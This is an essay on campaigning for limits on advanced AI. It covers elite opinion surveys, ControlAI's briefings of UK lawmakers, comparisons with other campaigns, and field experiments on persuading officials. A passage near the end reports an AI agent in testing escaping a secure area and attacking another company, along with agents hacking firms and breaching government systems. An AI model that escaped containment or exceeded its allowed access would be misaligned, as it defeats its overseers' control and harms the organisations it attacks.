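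### What surveys show about elite opinion

Many business leaders outside the AI industry were already worried about AI in 2023. Taylor (2023) reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* that 42% of 119 chief executives surveyed at an invitation-only Yale summit that June said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within ten years (8% said five years and 34% said ten). The other 58% said this could never happen and that they were "not worried". The respondents included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola.

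Those answers came from about 50 people at one event, before AI could do most of what it can now. They also concerned what AI could do, not what it probably will do. According to Futurism, 42% of the same chief executives said people were overstating the risk of AI. Still, the survey suggests that a campaigner shouldn't assume a business leader will find the subject absurd.

More recent surveys of chief executives have dealt more with competition. Chief Executive's *At CEO Forum In Washington, Little Support For Trump Economic Policies* reported that 73% at the Yale gathering in September 2025 said American capitalism could compete with China in the AI race. In *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain*, Apotheker (2026) reported that half of the chief executives in a Boston Consulting Group survey thought their job stability depended on getting AI right that year. Even the head of a supermarket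 chain may therefore have to keep up with AI to keep the job. A campaigner should probably tell such a person early in the meeting that a limit could leave existing models in use.

Wealthy people are likely to be wary of anything called regulation. In *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of the Wealthy* (2013), the political scientists Page, Bartels and Seawright reported a pilot survey of roughly the richest 1% of Americans. The respondents were extremely active in politics and much more conservative than the general public on taxes, economic regulation and especially social welfare.

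Technology founders differ from other rich people on taxes and social spending, but not on regulation. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, sent a survey to 4,245 founders and chief executives in early 2017 and received 691 responses. Most of the founders were Democrats, and 82% supported universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes. But when they had to choose between four combinations of policies, 60% wanted the government to tax the wealthy for social programmes and not regulate business tightly. Only about 21% chose either of the combinations that included tight regulation, compared with about 64% of Democratic donors.

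Self-interest doesn't fully explain this. Broockman and colleagues asked some founders whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and 93% said it was. They asked others about florists raising prices on holidays, which involves no technology company, and 96% said that was fair. Founders were also more hostile than other Democrats to regulating banks, health insurers and oil companies. Stanford computer science students already leaned the same way compared with biology students, which supports the idea that the industry attracts people with these views as well as instilling such views.

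None of these questions concerned a technology that might kill everyone, and a typical respondent ran a company of about 100 people, so the results don't show how an AI billionaire would react to a proposed limit. They are still a reason to expect resistance to a new regulator. Founders were also unusually internationalist, so they may be more comfortable with an agreement between countries that sets a few clear limits and otherwise leaves companies alone.

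Billionaires' views are harder to learn because they seldom state them. For *Billionaires and Stealth Politics*, Page, Seawright and Lacombe searched for everything the 100 richest Americans had said or done about several major policy issues over ten years. *The Ultra-Rich Are Ultra-Conservative* (Lacombe, 2019) reports that 92% gave money to a political cause and 36% hosted fundraisers or collected donations from others. Yet 96% said nothing in public about Social Security, the state pension system.

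A billionaire's silence about AI is almost no evidence of indifference, and the only way to learn their view may be to ask. But asking for a public stand means asking most billionaires to break a long habit of public silence. Giving money and making introductions are closer to what they already do.

### Using donors to reach officials

A wealthy supporter can help to get a meeting with a legislator. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested how much difference it makes if an office knows that its visitors donate to campaigns. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted House members to co-sponsor a bill banning a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group asked for meetings with the offices of all 191 representatives of one party who had not yet co-sponsored the bill.

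In each district, about a dozen of the group's members had agreed to attend, all of them campaign donors. Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into sets of three with similar representatives and picked one from each set at random. Those offices received an email requesting a meeting with "local campaign donors", while the emails to the rest described the attendees as "local constituents". The emails included no names and no claim that anyone had donated to that particular representative.

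| Most senior person the visitors met | "Constituents" (127 offices) | "Donors" (64 offices) |
|---|---|---|
| The representative | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The representative or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

Calling the visitors donors made little difference to whether they got a meeting, but a big difference to whom they met. The percentages are based on small numbers. Eight of the offices that were told the visitors were donors offered a meeting with the representative or the chief of staff, compared with three of the other offices. A gap that large would still arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap for meetings with representatives themselves is less certain, as it would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

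The experiment provides almost no evidence on whether the meetings changed anything. Nine representatives co-sponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions across the two groups, and some of them had never answered the emails. It is also unclear why offices treated donors better. They may have hoped for money, or assumed that donors knew more or cared more about the issue.

Donors' advantage may not extend to every kind of request. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez ran an experiment with freedom of information requests to local governments in five states and found no sign that donors had better access. The two results are compatible because officials are legally required to answer a records request, while a chief of staff can choose whom to meet.

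A donor is most useful when the campaigner needs to meet someone senior. Ordinary constituents will do nearly as well if the aim is only to inform an office about a danger. A donor who lives in the district is preferable, because everyone in the experiment was both a constituent and a donor, and nobody tested donors from other states. CREDO Action also presented its members as part of the representative's "base", so the result may not hold for a donor who supports the other party.

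## Running a private briefing

A briefing is a private meeting in which a campaigner tells an influential person about the danger and requests a specific action, called the ask. The best-documented briefings are those ControlAI has given in the UK Parliament since September 2024. ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, and City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Jaan Tallinn among its backers. ControlAI started with no contacts in Parliament. By May 2026, 125 legislators had signed its statement on the extinction risk from AI, but the government has not introduced the binding rules they asked for.

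### From a cold email to a signature

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes 140 first briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians and gave these briefings, usually with a colleague. The politician attended 126, and only staff attended the other 14. Members of the House of Commons (MPs) made up 42% of the sample, members of the House of Lords (peers) 35%, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures the rest.

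García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that ControlAI first looked for parliamentarians who were already interested in AI, but this was slow and reached few people. Emailing strangers worked better than expected. Many accepted a 45-minute briefing because they had no staff with time to research the subject. When someone didn't reply, ControlAI wrote again, several times if necessary. Nobody was angry about this, and some people were grateful. García Martínez tries to end each meeting by asking which colleague might be interested.

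Between 80% and 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, and one staff member said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". The briefing therefore starts with who is worried about AI, then explains why. García Martínez quotes a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and hands over the list of signatories, which includes the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of the leading AI companies. A politician who has read those names is much more likely to want to know why these people are worried. If a campaigner opens with "AI poses an extinction risk" instead, the politician asks how, and the campaigner has to defend an outlandish claim without being an expert.

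The explanation has to be simple enough for the politician to repeat, since colleagues and constituents will ask why they signed. ControlAI often says that AI is "grown, not built". Engineers train an AI system on huge amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they can't read the result as they would ordinary code. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that no engineer programs an AI system to deceive people or resist shutdown. García Martínez then compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to demonstrate safety first. Polls and press cuttings help show that voters care, and politicians often ask to keep the cuttings.

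Some objections come up repeatedly. When politicians suspect that company heads are exaggerating to attract investors, García Martínez points out that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees risked millions of dollars in shares to do the same. One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop anything too dangerous. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always manage to prevent harm, and the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman would be a good example. Others are defeatist because governments haven't even managed to get videos of suicides off the internet. A briefer can reply that this is a reason to act before a technology is released, while it can still be stopped.

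The briefer then asks the politician to sign a short statement. By signing, the politician endorses the experts' warning about extinction, agrees that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, but does not call for a ban. According to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, a parliamentarian only has to send "a quick email" to join, and their name and photograph then appear on the website.

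Making a request also helps ControlAI tell whether parliamentarians were persuaded or only being polite. Parliamentarians rarely tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time, so García Martínez looks at whether they sign, make an introduction or offer to sponsor an event.

About one in three politicians signed in the meetings up to May 2025. By May 2026 the rate was about 48.5%, counting only politicians who did not already support the campaign when the meeting began, according to an evaluation by lgonza and a co-author. About three full-time staff did the work.

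People who accept a meeting about AI are probably more open to the subject than people who ignore the email, so the 48.5% would not apply to Parliament as a whole. The meetings also can't explain all the signatures. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by May 2026, and even if each had been a first meeting with one unpersuaded politician, a 48.5% rate would have produced only about 80 signatures. The other 45 or so people presumably signed by email or had decided before their meeting. The evaluation attributes only 5 to 10 signatures to emails from constituents, so many of these people were probably following colleagues.

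That fits García Martínez's account of how support grew. The first ten supporters were the hardest to get, because signing seemed riskier when hardly anyone else had signed. The number of supporters then rose with each briefing, steadily reaching between 40 and 50. After that, supporters began introducing colleagues, and each new signature took less effort.

García Martínez also writes that the message is spreading "faster and faster", but the number of signatures doesn't show this. Supporters passed 100 in December 2025 and reached 125 five months later, a rate of about 5 a month, down from about 8 a month during 2025. At the end of July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as "more than 125". ControlAI had by then turned more of its attention to a ban, so the slowdown doesn't necessarily mean that interest was fading.

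### Consistency, next steps and the word "extinction"

Labour and Conservative politicians needed less difference in treatment than García Martínez would have expected. Party mattered less than whether someone knew some computer science, had worked on environmental problems or had a child in the technology industry. ControlAI gives every party the same message, and García Martínez's rule is "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." A campaigner who tells one party that the issue is jobs and another that it is China will lose the trust of both when their members talk to each other.

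One parliamentarian interrupted an explanation to ask what to do about the problem, adding, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." Because of this, García Martínez now mentions possible actions much earlier in the meeting. A signature is a good first action because it takes little time, but a willing supporter soon needs another, such as questioning a minister or proposing an amendment.

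It also helps to decide in advance which parts of a proposal are essential. García Martínez compares this to seeking a building permit, which it would be foolish to lose by insisting on a particular windowsill. A limit on AI probably has to cover all the main developers, but its advocates can compromise on which ministry enforces it.

The staffers and MPs who first saw the statement told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". ControlAI kept the word because experts had used it and extinction was the point of the campaign. García Martínez concluded that early advice often comes from very few people, and that changing a central message should take much more evidence than changing a minor one. This is sensible, although a stubborn campaigner could use the same reasoning to ignore any criticism. The signatures show that the advisers were wrong, but not that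 the word helped, since a milder statement might have won even more support.

### From signatures to bills

Some supporters went on to raise the threat from superintelligence in two House of Lords debates in January 2026. On 8 January, a peer cited the Anthropic chief executive's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, and recommended the film *Ex Machina* (Parallel Parliament, 2026). On 26 January, according to Westminster Brief, a peer quoted warnings from the head of MI5 and the government's AI Security Institute. Both speeches relied on trusted names, as ControlAI's briefings do.

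In March, 11 MPs from three parties proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency. ControlAI worked on the amendment with the Labour MP Alex Sobel, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. On 8 September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had drawn up, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and pursue an international agreement during the UK's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government declined.

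Backing a ban is a much stronger commitment than signing the original statement. Some of the statement's supporters have gone further. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, argued in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition (Browne, 2026). Ben Lake, a Welsh MP, secured the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, scheduled for 19 November (Davies, 2026).

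None of this has produced a ban. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government had not ruled out narrower measures on national security. But at the Labour Party's autumn conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres and its copyright law made training frontier models illegal. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quoted a lawyer who thought Narayan was overstating the law. Narayan refused to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". But Burnham plans to use the G20 presidency to develop a global code on AI, which could matter more than a British ban if it binds American and Chinese companies.

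It is hard to say how much of this activity ControlAI caused. The MP who opened a debate on AI in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI, another campaign group, for their help (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The news in autumn 2026 would also have alarmed many politicians without any briefing. AI agents had breached government systems in Australia and the United States. Burnham faced questions in the Commons after Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. ControlAI's main contribution may have been to have a bill and a long list of sympathetic politicians ready when these events occurred.

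### Comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight well-known British campaigns. They concluded that it was at or near the top for speed of recruitment in Parliament, and that it had fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign.

| Campaign | Whom it recruited, and to what | Number | Time | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
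| ControlAI | MPs, peers and devolved legislators, to a statement on AI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 |
| Zero Hour | MPs and peers, to a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | MPs, to a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | MPs, to a motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Conservative MPs, to a set of broad principles | Over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 |
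| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Conservative MPs, to letters against net zero policies | About 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2, informally |
| Results UK | Parliamentarians, to cross-party groups | Over 375 | 40 years | 6–8 |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge | Local councillors, to a pledge | 1,152 | 2 months | 1–3 |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | Voters, to a pledge | 223,737 | 12 months | Unknown |

These campaigns asked for such different things that ranking them means little. Joining a cross-party group is easier than backing a specific bill, and a voter's pledge is hardly comparable with either. The evaluators rate signing ControlAI's statement as a high commitment. That is fair for the first supporters, who risked looking foolish, but less fair for those who signed after many others had.

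ControlAI recruited MPs more slowly than the People's Pledge or the Big Ask. About 46 of its 125 signatories were MPs, or roughly 3 a month, compared with about 7 a month for the People's Pledge and nearly 10 for the Big Ask. Adjusted for the number of staff, ControlAI matched or beat the Big Ask but was still slower than the People's Pledge. However, ControlAI had a much harder start because it was raising a danger that most politicians had never considered. By contrast, polls showed 61% support for an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began, and around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask.

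The evaluators also count ControlAI's 16 months from December 2024, although García Martínez dates the first briefings and requests for support to September. Counting from September would lower the monthly rate by a fifth.

Both evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff founded. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. To their credit, the evaluators disclose this and invite criticism. But they also chose the comparison campaigns and recommend that donors give ControlAI more money.

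Most importantly, a politician who signed has not promised to defy their party leaders in a vote on a bill. ControlAI has mostly briefed backbenchers, while AI companies have concentrated on ministers, who decide what the government proposes. The Big Ask got a climate bill into the government's programme 18 months after its launch, and the bill became law in 2008. ControlAI has been going for more than 18 months without a government bill. Its figures also can't show how many politicians would have given their support without a briefing. Measuring that would require a randomly chosen comparison group who received no briefing, as in a field experiment.

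### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has since used the same method in other countries. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI in March, reported that it had briefed 279 lawmakers. By August it had briefed over 400 across the UK, Canada, Germany and the United States, according to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*.

In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, and the work led to parliamentary hearings where ControlAI and other critics of superintelligence testified. By August, more than 30 lawmakers had given their support, a smaller share of those briefed than in Britain, perhaps because the newer Canadian campaign asks for a ban.

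In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices over a similar period. Most of these American meetings were therefore with congressional staff, whereas most of the British ones were with politicians. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The timing alone is not a reason to credit ControlAI, because many people in Washington were worried about powerful new models by then.

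### A billionaire who listened to AI developers

Politicians are used to being lobbied, and taking public positions is part of their job. Briefings of the very rich are harder to study because they seldom leave a record. One exception is the hedge fund manager Paul Tudor Jones, who described on television what had alarmed him.

Tudor Jones attended an exclusive technology conference with a panel of four people who develop AI models. In a later session, participants had to agree or disagree that there was a 10% chance of AI killing half of humanity within 20 years. All four developers agreed, according to his account in Axios' *Paul Tudor Jones issues warnings about AI, tariffs*. If they were right, an average person would have about a 5% chance of being killed by AI in that time. Tudor Jones was vague about how AI would kill so many people, but mentioned "biohacking" and weapons.

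Paul Tudor Jones told CNBC about it on 6 May 2025. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Paul Tudor Jones To CNBC* quotes him as saying that he was no technology expert but had spent his whole life managing risk. He credited the developers with admitting that they were building something dangerous, but was disturbed that nobody was doing anything about it. He wanted President Trump to "get in the game and regulate this". He said the United States had taken 18 months to set up the Atomic Energy Commission, while large language models had already been around for 30 months.

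ControlAI opens its briefings with the names of worried developers, and Tudor Jones heard the warning from developers in person. But he said the "vast majority of the room" disagreed with the proposition, so hearing it from insiders was not enough for most people there. Tudor Jones had also recently heard Elon Musk say on a podcast that there was a 20% chance of annihilation, and someone who has made a fortune by taking unlikely losses seriously may be unusually ready to act on a 10% risk. It would make sense to approach other fund managers and insurers for the same reason, and to bring a developer to the meeting.

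On CNBC, Tudor Jones asked for regulation in general, which is a much weaker commitment than backing a specific limit that would cost an investor money.

### Whether to open with extinction

Some campaigners think leading with extinction is a mistake, because people act on harms that are close, concrete and possible to fight, such as a data centre in their town or a chatbot that befriends their child. Their best evidence is a randomised trial by the research group Social Change Lab, in which 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI. On an index of how willing each harm made people to act, environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. They also point out that PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition in one small Pennsylvania town gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre.

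ControlAI's signatures are the main evidence on the other side. A PauseAI organiser who used to favour recruiting people through other issues also gave up on the idea after about a year. A Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, but it got no response. Campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. These are anecdotes, and a post in a Facebook group is a weak test. Better evidence comes from experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms, so talking about extinction doesn't seem to distract people from other problems.

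Much of the disagreement comes from the difference in audience. Social Change Lab measured what moves members of the public after some reading, whereas ControlAI had 45 minutes in private with a politician who could ask questions. Even some people who want public campaigns to stop leading with extinction accept that doing so worked on parliamentarians. A campaign could open with one argument in Parliament and another on the doorstep, but only if both were honest parts of the same case, because politicians will see the leaflets too.

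Concern about nearer harms also tends to lead people to support different limits. Someone who objects to a data centre's water use may be satisfied if the company builds it elsewhere. Someone worried about deepfakes can support a law against deepfakes that does nothing to slow the race to superintelligence. A person who is going to press for a limit on AI development has to hear during the briefing why the technology itself could be catastrophic.

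Some recent incidents are as concrete as a data centre and bear directly on whether anyone could control a more powerful system. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that an agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Luciana Berger, a peer who is leading ControlAI's campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that dangers like this should lead to "urgent action". Before the Commons debate, Lake mentioned AI systems that had hacked companies and breached government systems, and then a former Anthropic engineer's warning of an existential threat. An incident of this kind is probably the best opening for a listener who would find extinction far-fetched, although a campaigner with access to many similar offices could easily test it against ControlAI's list of names.

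## Testing whether persuasion changes what officials do

A conversion rate such as ControlAI's 48.5% includes both people the campaign persuaded and sympathetic people who would have signed anyway, especially when signing involves little effort or risk.

The standard solution is to choose at random who gets the briefing. Suppose 200 politicians agree to a meeting, and a campaigner draws lots to brief 100 of them now and the other 100 next year. Six months later, 48 of the first group have signed a statement, as have 30 of the second group, who have only received an email about it. Because the groups were chosen at random, the briefing probably persuaded about 18 of the 48 signers in the first group.

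Researchers have run several experiments of this kind on officials. Some briefings clearly changed what officials did, while others had no detectable effect.

### Briefings that changed decisions

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues tested whether mayors act on research in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). They worked with Brazil's national confederation of municipalities, which held a convention for incoming mayors in 2016. They randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors to invite to a 45-minute session about sending reminder letters to taxpayers. A presenter described trials in which such letters had raised tax payments, took questions and handed out a short summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had received invitations phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders.

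Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, and keen mayors are more likely to attend. To avoid mistaking keenness for an effect of attending, Hjort and colleagues compared everyone they had invited with everyone they hadn't. An invitation raised the use of reminder letters by roughly 4 percentage points. Adjusting for the invited mayors who didn't come, attending raised it by about 10 points (4 ÷ 0.38), from a base of 32%.

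That estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from zero to about 21 points. Hjort and colleagues also accept that a simple recommendation, without any research behind it, might have worked just as well.

In *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer studied briefings in an American state legislature. A staffer for the Veterans Caucus, a group of legislators interested in military veterans, arranged to meet 76 legislators one at a time. The staffer briefed each of them on four bills chosen at random from a list of 16, explaining the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. Zelizer then checked which bills each legislator cosponsored, which means publicly adding their name in support.

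Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had heard about in a briefing, compared with 8.1% of the others, a difference of 5.4 points that would rarely arise by chance. Briefings had the most effect on legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills, and little or none on the rest. Briefings about AI would probably work similarly, with a first round prompting sympathetic politicians to show their support publicly long before it persuaded sceptics.

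One bill contained a serious drafting error when the staffer briefed legislators on it. The sponsor later corrected the error, but legislators who had been briefed were still about 17 points less likely to vote for the bill than those who had not. This is only one bill, and Zelizer singled it out after the event, but the result suggests that a briefing can lose votes for a badly written proposal.

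### Persuading one legislator and gaining two

Most legislators in that state shared a suite of offices with one or two colleagues, usually friends from the same party. Zelizer ran a second experiment the following year and used both to test whether a briefing also affected the recipient's officemates (Zelizer 2019, *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*). A briefing raised the recipient's own support by 4.5 points and an unbriefed officemate's by 3.5, so about eight officemates followed for every ten legislators the staffer persuaded.

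The officemates changed their positions several weeks later than the people briefed, and almost entirely on bills that reached a vote. Their support rose by 8.6 points on those bills, compared with 0.3 on bills that died in committee. Legislators seem to copy a colleague when they have to take a position and haven't had time to study the question. Early supporters of a limit on AI may therefore be most useful shortly before a vote.

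The eight-in-ten figure is less certain than it sounds. The officemate effect could plausibly be as small as 0.4 points or as large as 6.6. In the second experiment alone, the officemates moved 6.4 points, more than the 4.4 points for the legislators the staffer had briefed, according to Zelizer (2018), in *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”*. There is no obvious reason for second-hand information to work better than first-hand, so chance probably explains much of the difference.

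### Messages from constituents

Constituents have an advantage over anyone who briefs an official, because they can vote the official out. *Seeking Policy Impact?* (Bergan, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people in New Hampshire emailed their state legislators in favour of smoke-free workplaces. The emails raised support on critical votes by an estimated 20 percentage points. Each legislator received only about three emails, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, a review that applies this research to AI safety and other causes. So few emails can matter because a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people.

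In a later experiment in Michigan, phone calls from constituents raised legislators' support for an anti-bullying bill by 12 points. The campaign aimed to deliver 22 calls to some legislators and as many as 65 to others, but the extra calls did not visibly increase support.

A few emails would have much less effect on members of Congress, who were already getting 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that changing the result of a vote would take about 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress. The 2.2 million messages would cost about $58 million at the value the paper puts on volunteers' time. These are very rough extrapolations from one bill in each of two states, but they favour starting with state legislatures.

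### Four lobbying efforts that failed

The results for lobbyists are much less encouraging. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) persuaded three real lobbyists to let chance decide which legislators they gave information to. All three knew their legislature well.

| Who lobbied | Legislators in the experiment | What the lobbyist did | What counted as support |
|---|---|---|---|
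| A disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans | 81, in a southern state | Met legislators in their offices | Cosponsoring a bill |
| A private college's lobbyist | 210, in a northern state | Emailed a research sheet twice | Tweeting in favour |
| The same lobbyist a year later | 206, in the same state | Emailed and posted a research sheet | Tweeting in favour |
| The president of an association of colleges | 196, in the same state | Emailed economic forecasts | Tweeting in favour |

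The lobbying did not detectably increase support. In the first three experiments, lobbied legislators were 1 to 3 percentage points less likely to support the proposals than the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the fourth, nobody in either group tweeted.

The three email experiments are weak evidence that lobbying doesn't work. In one, when the lobbyist sent no research in either year, only 2.4% of legislators' responses were supportive tweets. Even if the research sheet had doubled that rate, an experiment of this size would have had only about a one in four chance of detecting the effect. The veteran's failure is more informative, because he met 22 of the 24 legislators on his list in person.

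### Why the staffer may have succeeded where the lobbyists failed

The experiment with the veteran was also Zelizer's second experiment, in which the caucus staffer gave other legislators the same information at the same time. Camp and colleagues estimate that the staffer raised support by about 4 points and that the veteran had no effect. They conclude that legislators trust nonpartisan staff more than outside advocates.

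This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. In Zelizer's supplementary figures, the staffer's effect is 4.4 points and the veteran's is 0.7, each with a standard error of nearly 4. The difference between them is smaller than its margin of error, so the two could have been equally persuasive. The experiment also had only one staffer and one veteran. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer describes giving the caucus briefings in person, so the comparison is between the political scientist who designed the study and a veteran. Any difference in their skill or manner would look like a difference in trust.

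Other experiments suggest that the setting and the messenger matter too. Camp and colleagues describe one in which lobbyists won over legislative staff by taking them to dinner, but not by making the same case in the capitol building. In another, phone calls from an interest group's employee had no effect, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents worked. Lobbyists may also have more influence while a bill is still being drafted. In all four of the failed efforts, the text was largely settled.

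ControlAI is an outside advocate, so its position is more like the veteran's than the staffer's. It could rely less on its own credibility by arranging for a parliamentary research service or an independent scientist to present the facts, then making its request separately.

### How officials weigh evidence

Many officials change their minds when they see research. In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials to predict how much a programme for young children would improve test scores, then showed many of them the result of a real study. On average, the officials moved their estimates towards the result, and moved further when the study had a large sample. About a quarter didn't move at all. The researchers found no sign that officials favoured results that agreed with what they already thought.

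*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports less flattering results from experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Policymakers were more optimistic and more certain about development programmes than researchers were, despite being less familiar with them. When participants saw results, they responded more to good news than to bad, and paid relatively little attention to how precise the results were. A warning about AI is bad news, and estimates of the danger are very imprecise. If the pattern carries over, officials may discount the warning and treat whatever figure they remember as more exact than it is. Giving them a range and explaining why experts disagree is more honest, but may not fix this.

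In *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019), Baekgaard and colleagues gave 954 Danish politicians information to interpret and found that the politicians' existing attitudes biased how they read it. Giving them more evidence made the bias stronger, which the researchers had not expected: they had predicted the opposite. This suggests that sending more reports to a sceptical politician can backfire.

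Politicians also think less of people who disagree with them. Bergan describes an experiment by Butler and Dynes in which officials rated an imaginary constituent as less knowledgeable when the constituent's letter opposed their own view. Bergan and two colleagues later found that citing a study in the letter made officials more likely to accept that the writer understood the issue, with no apparent downside. Citing one good source may therefore work better than sending a large amount of material. Polls may impress politicians less than campaigners hope. *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* (Kalla 2018) reports a field experiment in which most state legislators did not care to learn what the public thought.

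For a coordinated limit, it also matters which officials favor international agreements. Hafner-Burton, LeVeck, Victor and Fowler studied this in *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation* (2014) by having 92 policy elites and 509 students play games and answer a survey about trade treaties. People who were more patient, or better at predicting how others would respond in a game, preferred treaties with more countries in them. Adding an enforcement mechanism made people more willing to ratify a treaty, but skill at strategic reasoning had about twice as large an effect.

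Campaigners can't give officials a patience test, but people who have negotiated treaties or planned military strategy are promising people to approach, and a briefing for them should explain how a limit would be enforced. Evidence from trade treaties is only indirect, because members mostly expect to gain money from those treaties, whereas under a limit they would have to give something up.

### How far the results apply to AI

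These experiments mostly asked officials for something easy. Reminder letters are cheap, and few politicians want to be seen opposing veterans. The state Zelizer studied had 579 registered lobbyists, none of whom represented a veterans' group. A limit on frontier AI would cost some of the world's richest companies a lot of money, and they can follow every briefing with one of their own. They would also look for drafting errors in a bill, so it makes sense to have independent lawyers check it before showing it to anybody else.

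The evidence is also more contested. The Brazilian mayors heard about several trials whose results agreed, but no one can run repeated trials of superintelligence. A politician who wants a reason to do nothing can find an expert who thinks the danger is small.

Higher stakes could make officials more or less likely to act. An official who comes to believe that AI might kill their children has a far stronger motive to act than a mayor who learns about reminder letters. But that official also has more to lose by being wrong, and may wait for party leaders to act first. It would be surprising if a single briefing moved votes on a binding AI limit by as much as the 10 points in Brazil. Getting a politician to ask a question in Parliament is a more realistic aim for a first meeting.

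### A trial that an advocacy group could run

An advocacy group with a few staff can't brief every legislator at once, so it could set the order by lottery. Each legislator who agreed to a meeting would get a date either within the month or six months later. Just before the later meetings began, the staff would compare what the two sets of legislators had done. Everyone would eventually get a briefing, and the main drawback would be the delay.

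The outcome should be an action that takes effort and appears in official records, such as sponsoring an amendment, questioning a minister or voting against the party line. The group should publish its choice of outcome before it starts, so that it isn't tempted to pick whichever one looks best at the end.

The number of legislators needed depends on how common the action is without a briefing (p₀) and with one (p₁):

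number in each group = 7.84 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 7.84 comes from two common standards. The trial should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the assumed size and only a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none.

Suppose that 5% of legislators would act without a briefing. The alternative to a waiting list is to copy the Brazilian design and draw lots for the invitations. If only 30% of the people invited accept, this dilutes the effect and requires a far larger trial:

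| Share who act after a briefing | Total needed with a waiting list | Total needed with random invitations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 864 | 7,546 |
| 15% | 276 | 2,110 |
| 25% | 94 | 634 |

The waiting list is the better choice for a small organisation. ControlAI could run a trial with 276 legislators, since it has already briefed more people than that. The trial would measure the effect only on people willing to meet, but a briefing can't reach anyone else. The top right-hand figure is larger than the number of state legislators in the United States.

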